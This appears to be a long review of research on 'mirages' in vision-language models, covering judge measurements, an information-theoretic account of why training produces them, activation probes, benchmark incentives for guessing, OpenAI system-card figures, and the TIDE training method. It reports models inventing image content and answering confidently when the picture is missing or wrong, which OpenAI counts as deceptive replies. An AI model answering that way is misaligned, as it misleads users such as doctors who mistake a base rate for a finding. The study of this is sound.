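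The choice of judge matters a great deal for wrong pictures. Most of the replies that the first judge counted as mirages either pointed out the problem or described what the wrong picture showed. People who labelled a sample by hand counted 39.4% of this model's replies as mirages, averaged over black and wrong pictures, while the first judge counted 74.1% and the second 44.8%. On black pictures, both judges agreed well with the human labels. Asadi and colleagues' type of judge therefore seems adequate for blank pictures but greatly overcounts mirages for wrong ones. The model invented less with wrong pictures than with black ones, perhaps because a wrong picture gave it something true to describe.

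Ahmed and colleagues removed pictures only in their test of the five other models, so there are no comparable figures here for a missing picture. The 72.6% may not hold for a missing picture, because a black one still gives the model pixels to process.

Miah and colleagues tested some models that came out after Asadi and colleagues' study. A quarter of their test inputs were valid, so a model that answered everything would get a mirage rate of 75% by their definition. Multiplying their figures by 4/3 gives the rate among black and wrong pictures alone:

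| Model | Told to answer without explanation | Told to classify the picture first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.5% | 80.9% |

Under the first prompt, the model had to give only its answer, or a single letter if there were options. A reply of "B" expresses no doubt, so the judge counted it as a mirage even if the model might have expressed doubt in a longer reply. Under the second prompt, the model had to label the picture as related to the question, unrelated, or blank or noise, and answer only if it was related. Here a mirage means that the model labelled an unsuitable picture as related.

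The drop between the columns shows that the three larger models could usually identify an unsuitable picture but didn't mention the problem unless asked. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B mostly failed to identify one even when asked. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect of terse prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An instruction to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, as measured by the judge with captions.

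Asking for a label can lead a model to reject valid pictures. Phi-3.5-Vision, another small model, had a mirage rate of only 11.9% with the second prompt because it labelled almost every picture as unrelated, including valid ones. The larger models struggled to report black pictures under the terse prompt, but ordinary software can detect them easily. Miah and colleagues' check of brightness and contrast caught all 4,751 black pictures in their collection and wrongly flagged only 120 real ones.

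Hao and Floresca took scans and photographs that MedGemma, Google's medical model, had interpreted correctly and confidently, and gradually degraded them with noise or blur until only a black image was left. The model could abstain at every step. The researchers looked for the first step at which the share of confident, correct answers was no higher than a model could achieve by always naming the most common class. They call any answer at this step a mirage, even a correct one. MedGemma's mirage rate ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the type of image and the type of damage.

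Those figures are not comparable with the rates on Phantom-0, because a picture at this step may still contain some evidence. They do show that a model given the option to abstain may still not use it when the picture deteriorates. Another model, Ovis, had the opposite problem with a collection of retinal photographs, abstaining on every undamaged one. It never abstained on undamaged photographs in a collection of skin lesions.

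## Why models answer when the image is missing

A vision-language model may have learned to answer some questions from their wording alone, so a missing picture changes its answers little. Or the model may read pictures well but never have learned what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues derive both possibilities from how developers train these models. Most of the derivation is exact, but the explanation of what a mirage contains depends on an assumption that nobody has tested directly.

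### What ignoring the image costs

In training, a model receives an image v and a question q, and its loss is −log p(a | q, v), where a is the correct answer. If the true probabilities of the answers are p and the model predicts r, its average loss is

Σ p(a) · (−log r(a)) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ r).

The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that no prediction can remove. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far r is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The best model therefore predicts the true probabilities, given the information it uses. If it uses both image and question, its average loss is H(A | Q, V). If it ignores the image, the best it can do is predict how common each answer is for that question, with an average loss of H(A | Q). Ignoring the image costs the difference:

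H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that 90% of the answers to some type of question are "yes", and that the image always settles the matter. Then H(A | Q, V) is zero, and the cost is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47 bits per answer.

Ignoring an image that settles the answer adds 1 bit to a model's average loss when "yes" and "no" are equally common, and almost 10 bits when the answer is a three-digit house number and all numbers are equally likely. The added loss is smaller if the image leaves some doubt.

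Ignoring the image still adds 0.47 bits to the loss, so the model with the lowest loss reads the image. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that training ends with a model that ignores it. They add that the language part of the model has already been trained extensively on text, so it predicts many answers well from the start and leaves the visual part little to learn from. The arithmetic of the loss partly supports this. Each training example raises the score of the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If "yes" is correct in nine examples out of ten and the model gives it 90% from the question alone, this factor is 0.1 for those nine and 0.9 for the tenth, or 0.18 on average. For an evenly split question, it is 0.5.

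Current models do read images when a question requires it. When Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, accuracy averaged 12% without the images and 89% with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it averaged 41% without the images and 43% with them. The models pointed out the missing image in 43% of replies on DocVQA but in only 3% on MedXpertQA-MM. One would expect this pattern if models learn to rely on the image only where it helps. Across ten such question sets, the more the images improved accuracy, the less often the models answered without them (a correlation of −0.87).

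However, the correlation nearly disappears within each type of question, at −0.07 among multiple-choice questions and −0.05 among open-ended ones. The models may answer multiple-choice questions simply because there are options to choose from, regardless of how much the image would have helped.

### The case that training leaves open

Even a model that reads every training image perfectly could produce mirages. The loss is an average over the training examples, and in the usual datasets every example has an image that fits its question. The loss therefore doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is missing, but the softmax still produces some answer in that case.

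Up to this point the argument requires only that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that the question makes likely:

p(a | q, ∅) = Σ_v p(a | q, v) · p̂(v | q).

When the image is missing, a model may answer based on how likely different images are to accompany a question like the one asked, as learned from its training data. This is an assumption, since nothing in the loss requires it. If one image, or one kind of image, is much likelier than the rest, the model would answer roughly as if it had received that one.

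The assumption would explain why Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses were skewed towards disease. People tend to publish and ask about images that show something noteworthy, so diseased scans may be more common in the training data than in a clinic. If 60% of the chest X-rays in the data showed a disease, compared with 20% of those that doctors take, a model that averages over the training images would report disease 60% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this explanation fits the skew, but they did not measure how common the diseases are in any training set.

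If p̂(v | q) matches the true shares of images in the training data, the sum in the formula equals p(a | q) by the law of total probability. This is what the best model that ignores images would predict. A model that fills in an image and a model that relies on the wording would then give each answer with the same frequency, so no one could tell from the answers which process produced them.

Models' descriptions of missing images don't settle why they answer either. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual details in mirages and those in answers about real images. When a model had no image, it often described one that would justify its answer. It could have derived the answer from the description, or chosen the answer first and described an image to fit.

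One experiment supports the claim about missing supervision. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B further training only on questions paired with their correct images. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate on black and wrong pictures rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The released model sometimes flagged a bad picture, but after this ordinary training it rarely did. Part of the rise in mirage rate may be due to answer style, because the training answers were only a few tokens long, and instructing the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate nearly as much.

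The experiment also shows that the released model had somehow learned to flag bad pictures. Commercial chat models sometimes report a missing image too, so their training probably includes such cases or similar ones. For these models, "rarely supervised" is probably more accurate than "never supervised".

### Visual expectations learned from text

A model that fills in a likely image must have learned what images usually show, and it may be able to learn this from text alone. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then connected each to an image encoder and trained it briefly on images. The text mixture still affected how well the models handled images. A small amount of text describing the visible world was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping. Adding text rich in reasoning, such as code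 and mathematics, kept improving performance until it made up about 75% of the mixture. The best mixture for visual tasks was roughly 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

Han and colleagues use "visual prior" to mean the knowledge and abilities that language models learn from text, not a probability distribution. Their results show that language models learn a lot about how things look, but they don't show whether the models can infer which image is most likely given a particular question.

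In an experiment more relevant to mirages, Han and colleagues first trained two models on questions about images with the images withheld, and then trained them normally. This "blind" stage raised the average score over 16 visual benchmarks from 37.3 to 38.2 for one model and from 38.6 to 39.6 for the other. Scores rose most on questions that draw on general knowledge, and fell by about one point on questions about text and charts in images, where the wording offers few clues to the answer. Rewarding a model for answering without images can thus improve its benchmark scores. Han and colleagues advise against making this standard practice, because a model should point out that an image is missing.

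They also sent a range of models two questions without images. One asked which of four things was visible: a purple and white striped wall, a person's arm, a purple triangle or a building. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wall and GPT-5 chose the arm. Kimi K2 also chose the arm and QwQ-32B chose the triangle, although both are language models that cannot take images. Two questions that require a short answer are weak evidence, but they show that a model can answer as if it had an image even if it was never trained on images.

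This suggests a simpler source of mirages than the one Ahmed and colleagues propose. Web pages often discuss a picture that is lost when developers extract the text, so language models may already have learned to continue such passages as if the picture were there. Such passages could be common. When Han and colleagues had a language model classify passages from web pages, it labelled 27% as naming or describing visible things, though they did not count how many of these had lost a picture.

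### Worse than the language model underneath

One might expect a vision-language model without an image to behave like the language model it was built from. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5, which developers made by connecting an image encoder to the language model Vicuna and training the combination on images. The researchers gave both models the same multiple-choice questions about science and other school subjects, which involved no images, and did the same with a newer pair from the Qwen family:

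| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B (language only) | 53.9% | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.8% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (language only) | 83.4% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0% | 0.08 |

LLaVA was much less accurate than Vicuna and far too confident. If all of its calibration error came from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 82%, roughly twice its accuracy. The gap between the two models is much smaller in the newer pair, and part of it may be unrelated to images, because that pair consists of a base language model and an instruction-tuned vision-language model.

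In another test, LLaVA answered 88.3% of questions about photographs correctly when given the photograph and 72.3% when given a written description instead. Its calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.25. The researchers then had an image generator draw a new picture from each description. With these pictures, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and calibration error fell to 0.15. The generator worked only from the descriptions, so it could not restore details they left out. Lost information therefore can't explain the whole decline, and LLaVA seems to work less well without an image.

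These results fit the idea that a missing image is an unfamiliar input. They fit less well with the idea that the model averages over likely images, because correct averaging gives well-calibrated answers. In the X-ray example, a model that averaged correctly would report disease with 60% confidence and, on cases like those in its training data, be right 60% of the time. A model that settled on a single likely image would be nearly 100% confident and still right only 60% of the time. LLaVA's overconfidence looks more like that of the single-image model, but LLaVA was already poorly calibrated with images. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, its calibration error was 0.31 with the images and 0.38 without them.

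The researchers also trained a small module that reads the question and produces numbers to use in place of the missing image. With it, LLaVA's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 39.8% to 62.2%, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.04. Black pictures, white pictures and random numbers produced no similar improvement. The module's output, which the researchers call "imagined", need not resemble an image, because they trained the module to produce whatever made the correct answers more likely. With the module, LLaVA also outperformed Vicuna, which does not need an image, so the output may work mainly as a learned instruction for answering multiple-choice questions.

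### Subtracting the text-driven part

Researchers can also study a model's expectations by degrading the image and seeing which answers remain. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) reports that when noise covers a photograph, models are more likely to invent objects that are common in the training data or that often appear alongside something in the scene, such as a dining table. This is good evidence that what models invent follows the training data, at least for degraded images.

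The paper uses this effect to correct answers about clear images. The model computes its scores for the next word twice, once with the clean image v and once with a noisy copy v′, and the software combines them:

z = (1 + α) · z(v) − α · z(v′),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that a photograph shows a table with a vase but no fork. With the clean image, "fork" scores 2.0 and "vase" 1.8, so the model would write "fork". With the noisy copy, "fork" scores 2.2 and "vase" only 0.5. If α is 1, the combined scores are 1.8 for "fork" and 3.1 for "vase". In terms of probabilities, the method divides by what the model would have written anyway, much as Zhao and colleagues divided by GPT-3's answer to "N/A".

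The subtraction also penalises correct words that the model could have guessed. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) explains that a filter therefore limits the choice to words that are reasonably probable given the clean image, but argues that contrastive methods still fail to reduce invented objects. *ClearSight* (2025) lists two other drawbacks: the second computation makes the model much slower, and removing the language-driven part makes its text less coherent.

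Visual contrastive decoding can remove a model's expectations only if the image has content to compare them with, so it doesn't help when the image is missing. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a variant that uses the model's scores from a run without an image as the reference. If the user sent no image, the two sets of scores are identical, and the subtraction returns the original scores: (1 + α)z − αz = z. Adding noise to a black picture should also change little, because the picture has no content with or without the noise.

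### Probes for shortcuts and false images

A model's answer doesn't show whether the model used a text shortcut or filled in the missing image, so researchers have begun to examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from the activations whether a model had used an image it was given.

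For this they needed examples of both kinds, so they had the model answer each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the reply without the image expressed uncertainty or said that the image was needed. They left out all other cases.

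To keep the probes from relying on the topic, GPT-4o-mini rephrased each question four times. If some versions led to a mirage-like reply and others to a non-mirage-like one, the researchers took one of each as a matched pair with the same image and nearly the same question. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the activations h and turns it into a probability, σ(wᵀh + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A second type of probe uses the difference between the activations with and without the image. For comparison, a third classifier used only the words of the reply. The table shows how often each was right for probes trained on matched pairs, where guessing gives 50%:

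| Model and question set | Words of the reply | Activations | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

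The result in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the probe can succeed just by measuring how much the two replies differ. The labels depend on whether the replies are alike, and the researchers usually averaged the activations over the words of each reply. Nearly identical replies will tend to have similar activations.

The ordinary probe is the fairer test, and it beat the word-based classifier by about 1 to 13 percentage points. Some datasets were tiny, with only 18 examples for Ovis on MedXpertQA. On a larger collection without matched pairs, the word-based classifier beat the linear probe on all three question sets for both models. The activations probably carry some information about these labels beyond the choice of words, but the evidence is modest.

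### Two proposed mechanisms

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. The model may answer from the question and ignore the image, which they call textual bias, or it may form false visual content internally and answer from that, which they call a spurious image. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans, so the researchers suspect that mirages there are mostly of the second kind and that the other two sets contain both.

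To support this, they measured how much the text of a question helps a model find the right answer. Their Prior Harnessing Index is

PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q_∅),

where a* is the correct answer, Q is the question without its image, and Q_∅ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, this means that the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro but only about two thirds as likely on VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD, mirage-like replies were also more common where the index was low, with a correlation of −0.36. The researchers conclude that the model could not have got those answers from the text and must have relied on a false image.

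A low index may indicate a misleading shortcut instead of a false image, because the index only tracks the correct answer. Suppose a model has learned to answer "no" to any question about a collapsed lung. Whenever the right answer is "yes", the question lowers the probability the model gives that answer, so the index is negative even though the model is relying entirely on the text.

Another of their results counts against a simple version of the two-mechanism explanation. GPT-5-mini sorted the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions into those that people could answer from the text and those that need the image. If the two groups involved different mechanisms, a probe trained on one group should do worse on the other. Accuracy was between 58% and 61% for all four combinations of training and test groups. The researchers reply that the questions a person needs an image for may not be the ones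 a model needs it for.

The paper presents the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and acknowledges that its labels are rough and its evidence only correlational. A causal test would change the activations along the direction a probe found and check whether the model starts or stops relying on the image.

### Neurons that respond to absent words

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) ran a causal test of a related signal in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*. They collected 600 pairs of photographs that differ in one element, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 88.6% of open questions, such as what the dog was lying on, and 95.2% of yes-or-no questions whose answer was "yes". But when a question named something that wasn't in the photograph, it correctly answered "no" only 48.0% of the time.

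The researchers then compared how strongly each neuron responded to words for things that were in the photograph and words for things that were not. They sorted the responses into bins and gave each neuron the score

S = 1 − Σ_k √(P_k · A_k),

where P_k and A_k are the shares of responses in bin k for present and absent things. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Neurons with high scores were most common in the middle layers of the network.

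To test whether these neurons affect the answers, the researchers altered 900 of them, about 0.26% of the total. Setting their activations to zero lowered accuracy on the "no" questions from 48.0% to 41.5%, and doubling them raised it to 50.5%. Altering the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The neurons therefore have a small effect on the answers.

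A linear classifier could extract more from the signal. The researchers replaced LLaVA's answer with "no" whenever the classifier flagged a word as absent, and with "yes" otherwise. Accuracy on the "no" questions rose to 77.5%, while accuracy on the "yes" questions fell from 95.2% to 89.5%. These scores measure the classifier, because LLaVA's own answer no longer counted. The replacement did not improve accuracy on the "no" questions for the newer Gemma 3 12B, which already got 86.7% of them right.

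### Does the model know?

Signals like this can be read as evidence that a model detects that the image is missing and answers anyway. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar signal in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A linear probe on its activations distinguished suitable pictures from black or wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.83, even though the model produced mirages for nearly half of the unsuitable pictures. Their labels are more reliable than those in *Mirage Probes* because the researchers knew which picture they had sent.

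A successful probe shows only that the information is present, which is a low bar. A black or missing picture changes the model's input, and some trace of the difference will almost inevitably survive in the later layers. We wouldn't normally call that trace knowledge, just as we wouldn't say an envelope knows it contains a letter because its weight shows that it does.

A stricter test is whether the absence neurons influence the answer. They do, but only by a few percentage points. An even stricter test is whether the model can report the problem when asked. The larger models in Miah and colleagues' study usually could, while Gemma 3 4B mostly could not. It seems fair to say, in a modest sense, that the larger models know when a picture is unsuitable.

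The absence neurons have not been tested with missing images. Kim, Ryu and colleagues always supplied a photograph and varied only whether it contained the thing named in the question. When there is no image, everything named in the question is absent, so the neurons might respond strongly to every word. But if their response depends on comparing words with a picture, they might hardly respond at all.

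## Training models to say that nothing is there

Whether a model should answer or decline depends on how likely it is to be right and how costly an error would be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is more than declining earns when

p > c / (1 + c).

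When c is 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and when c is 9, it should answer if it is more than 90% sure. When c is 0, it should always guess.

Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that most benchmarks set c at 0 and so reward guessing. For example, a model may know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines the others and about 70 if it guesses. With c at 1, guessing would lower its score to about 40. Developers who choose between models by benchmark scores will therefore tend to choose models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) points for each error, so that a model does best by answering only when its confidence is above t.

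Training can have the same flaw. If a model learns to reason by trial and error and gets a reward only for a correct final answer, c is 0 during training too. Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as problems that lack a necessary fact or rest on a false premise. Reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. These results fit the argument about incentives, but the benchmark did not vary the rewards to test it.

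### Sure of the answer without the evidence

The rule gives an awkward result when a model can be confident from the question alone. Suppose a doctor asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the upload fails, and 95% of such patients have none. With c at 9, the threshold is 90%, so under the rule the model should answer "no fracture". Over 1,000 such failed uploads, it would be right 950 times and miss all 50 fractures.

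A higher penalty for missed fractures could change the decision, but it wouldn't address the main problem. The doctor would still mistake a base rate for a finding, as they would with a classifier that labels a blank scan "normal". Better calibration wouldn't help because the 95% is already accurate.

A model can therefore have two separate reasons to decline. A blurred X-ray may leave it only 60% sure of its answer, and the rule above covers this case. If the X-ray is missing, the model lacks the evidence that the question is about and should point this out, however sure it is. Ahmed and colleagues train models to decline for the second reason, so the correct response depends on whether the picture supports the question, regardless of whether a guess would probably be right.

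The model can report that no X-ray arrived and still add that 95% of such patients have no fracture. The doctor then has all the information the model has and knows to send the X-ray again.

### OpenAI's questions about missing charts

OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on tasks the model could not complete, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model. Some were coding tasks that needed a network connection the model didn't have. In others, the browsing tool returned errors, or the developers had removed important content, such as an image, from the request. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

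To test the result, OpenAI took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and removed all the charts. It repeated the test for later models:

| Model | What OpenAI counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Replies classified as deceptive | 87% |
| GPT-5 | Replies classified as deceptive | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Attempts to answer, strict output format | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Attempts to answer, lenient format | 34.1% |
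| GPT-5.2 | Attempts to answer, strict output format | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Attempts to answer, lenient format | 54% |

The fall from 87% to 9% is large, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same kind of failure and apparently had not done so with o3, its previous reasoning model. The improvement carried over only weakly to other unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions that called for it, compared with 44% for o3. Using their own questions without images, Asadi and colleagues later found high mirage rates for OpenAI's models.

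The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 may come from a change in what was measured. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the measure as whether the model attempts an answer. A guess that the model admits is a guess counts as an attempt but is not deceptive, so the new description could include replies that the old one left out.

The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is easier to interpret, because both results come from the same report. OpenAI attributes it partly to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer". Replying that the chart is missing breaks such an instruction, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. But the strict format accounts for only part of the rise, because GPT-5.2 answered about 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 even under a lenient format. GPT-5.1 answered equally often under the strict and lenient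 formats.

Other kinds of deception showed mixed changes from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The deception rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in ordinary use and barely changed in tests with a broken browsing tool (9.4% to 9.1%), but it rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on coding tasks designed to be impossible. A model can therefore become more honest in ordinary use while getting worse at reporting a missing image.

It is hard to tell how OpenAI's newer models would do with missing images, because the main safety evaluations in three later reports give no missing-image rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) measures deception on typical conversations instead. It also notes that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking when information might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts deceptive behaviour from past ChatGPT conversations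 but excludes those with images.

The closest test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a task that needs a search tool when the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the problem one-tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the results for GPT-5.2 show that a model's honesty about broken tools poorly predicts its honesty about missing images.

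### TIDE's contrast between pictures

Ahmed and colleagues describe their training method, TIDE, in much more detail. They attribute mirages to the usual training loss, and they base TIDE's two stages on that explanation. The first stage is meant to stop the model from ignoring pictures, and the second teaches it what to say when a picture is useless.

For the first stage, they define how much a picture v helps the correct answer a to a question q:

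A(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, ∅),

where ∅ is a black picture. The model then receives the correct picture v₀ and four wrong ones, and its loss is

−log [ e^A(v₀) / (e^A(v₀) + … + e^A(v₄)) ].

A model that ignores pictures gives all five the same value, so the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. Only a model that uses the pictures can do better. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if developers add this loss to the usual one, no model that ignores pictures can be optimal, provided the pictures carry some information about the answers.

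In a preliminary study with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this contrast lowered the mirage rate only from 75.9% to 71.8%, as measured by a judge that reads only the replies. The drop was small even though the training improved what it directly targeted. In a check on 64 training questions, the share for which the correct picture ranked first rose from 75% to 94%.

The failure occurs because the formula's term for the black picture is the same for all five candidates, and softmax depends only on differences, so the term cancels. Training on this loss therefore teaches the model which picture best supports an answer, but not how to respond when no picture does.

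The final method uses a different contrast, which the theorem does not cover. It converts the question and five candidate pictures into lists of numbers and rewards the model when the correct picture has the highest cosine similarity to the question. It doesn't use the answers at all, and it changes only the projector, the part that turns the image encoder's output into input for the language model. By itself, this stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. (These figures, like those that follow unless noted, come from a judge that also reads a caption of the picture.)

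### Four versions of every question

Most of the effect comes from the second stage. Ahmed and colleagues took 3,000 questions from ten sources, including medical scans, documents and video frames, and paired each with four pictures. With the correct picture, the model learned to give the correct answer. With a black picture, it learned to reply that it couldn't answer because the picture was blank. The other two were a wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's scan, and a wrong picture of a different kind. For both, it learned to reply that the picture didn't show what the question was about. This training adjusts a small set of added weights in the language model and leaves the rest unchanged.

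The researchers applied both stages to ten open models, training three more than once with different random seeds, for 15 runs in total. The mirage rate on unsuitable pictures fell in every run. It ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family started with lower rates, but even the 72-billion-parameter version had a rate of 28.1% before training and 10.1% after.

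The averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the errors remained:

| Picture | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong picture of another kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture of the right kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct picture | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

People who labelled a sample of replies from one run counted 39.4% as mirages before training and 11.8% after it, while the judge counted 44.8% and 13.9%, so the reduction isn't an artefact of the judge. It also doesn't seem to come from tuning to the test, because the mirage rate also fell in every run on the 288 of the 1,000 test questions for which the researchers had seen neither the question nor related material.

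Training also helped with unfamiliar questions. When the researchers left one of the ten sources out of the second stage and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full method with all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark for which they made the unsuitable pictures differently, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on correct pictures stayed at about 56%.

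None of the four versions omits the picture entirely. A model receives a different input when no picture is attached, so the near-zero rate on black pictures may not hold for failed uploads.

### Why another patient's scan is hard

It can be impossible to tell from a scan and a question that the scan is of the wrong patient. Asking whether the lungs are clear makes sense for any chest X-ray, and only the hospital's records would show the mismatch. Some of the remaining mirages may therefore occur because no model could detect the error.

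Such cases also explain why the two kinds of error tend to occur together. If the model can't distinguish correct scans from wrong ones, it is trained on nearly identical inputs, half paired with an answer and half with a refusal. The loss is lowest when the model gives each response a probability of about 50%, so it answers some questions about wrong scans and declines some about correct ones.

The preliminary study's results fit this explanation. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 59% of wrong chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, as scored by the judge that reads only replies. It declined to answer for 33% of correct ones. For scanned documents, which differ more obviously from one another, the figures were 8% and 5%. Across the ten sources, the two error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82, although each rate comes from only 39 questions.

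### The price of false abstention

False abstention varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. The contrast was greater for InternVL3-8B, where one run had a mirage rate of 13.5% and a false abstention rate of 6.2%, while another had rates of 2.9% and 44.3%.

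Much of this variation seems to come from the models' thresholds for abstaining rather than from how well they judge pictures. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the score of the token that begins a refusal in one trained model, which lowered false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When this model and one from another training run had equal rates of false abstention, their mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.1 before the adjustment. A developer can therefore move the threshold after training, as the decision rule requires when the harm from errors changes.

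The right threshold also depends on how often unsuitable pictures occur. They make up three quarters of TIDE's training examples but probably a much smaller share of ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unsuitable, with the three kinds equally common. Based on the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would prevent about 36 mirages and cause about 1,200 additional false abstentions. It would be worthwhile only if a mirage did at least 34 times as much harm as a false abstention. If one picture in ten were unsuitable, a mirage would need to do only three times as much harm.

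This somewhat overstates the loss of correct answers, because the model would have answered some of the declined questions wrongly anyway. Accuracy on correct pictures was 47.0% before training and between 45.7% and 52.6% after. But the model had also learned the short answer style of these benchmarks, which raised its score and hid the loss of some correct answers from learning to decline. In a separate comparison, training on all four versions raised accuracy from 49.0% to 51.8%, while training on correct pictures alone raised it to 56.2%.

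### What the training examples must include

To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of them, without the first stage. The first three columns of figures give the mirage rates for each kind of unsuitable picture:

| Training examples | Black | Wrong, right kind | Wrong, other kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
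| Correct pictures only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong picture | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

A model trained on black pictures learned to recognise them but still answered questions about nearly all pictures that didn't match the question. Training on mismatched pictures generalised better, though the model still produced mirages for about a fifth of black pictures. Similarly, when researchers gave fooling images their own label, classifiers learned to recognise the style of those images rather than the absence of an object.

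The last row shows that learning to refuse is not enough. That model was trained to give the same refusal to questions that a correct picture couldn't answer, but it was never trained on unsuitable pictures. Wrong pictures picked at random from the training set worked about as well as those chosen to be of the right or the wrong kind, and one refusal for all cases worked as well as two.

The first stage may not be necessary. In the preliminary study, the mirage rate was 8.6% with both stages and 8.8% with the second alone. On MMStar the first stage helped slightly (5.2% with it, 7.3% without). The researchers did not run the second stage alone on the other nine models, so it is unknown whether the first stage helped them.

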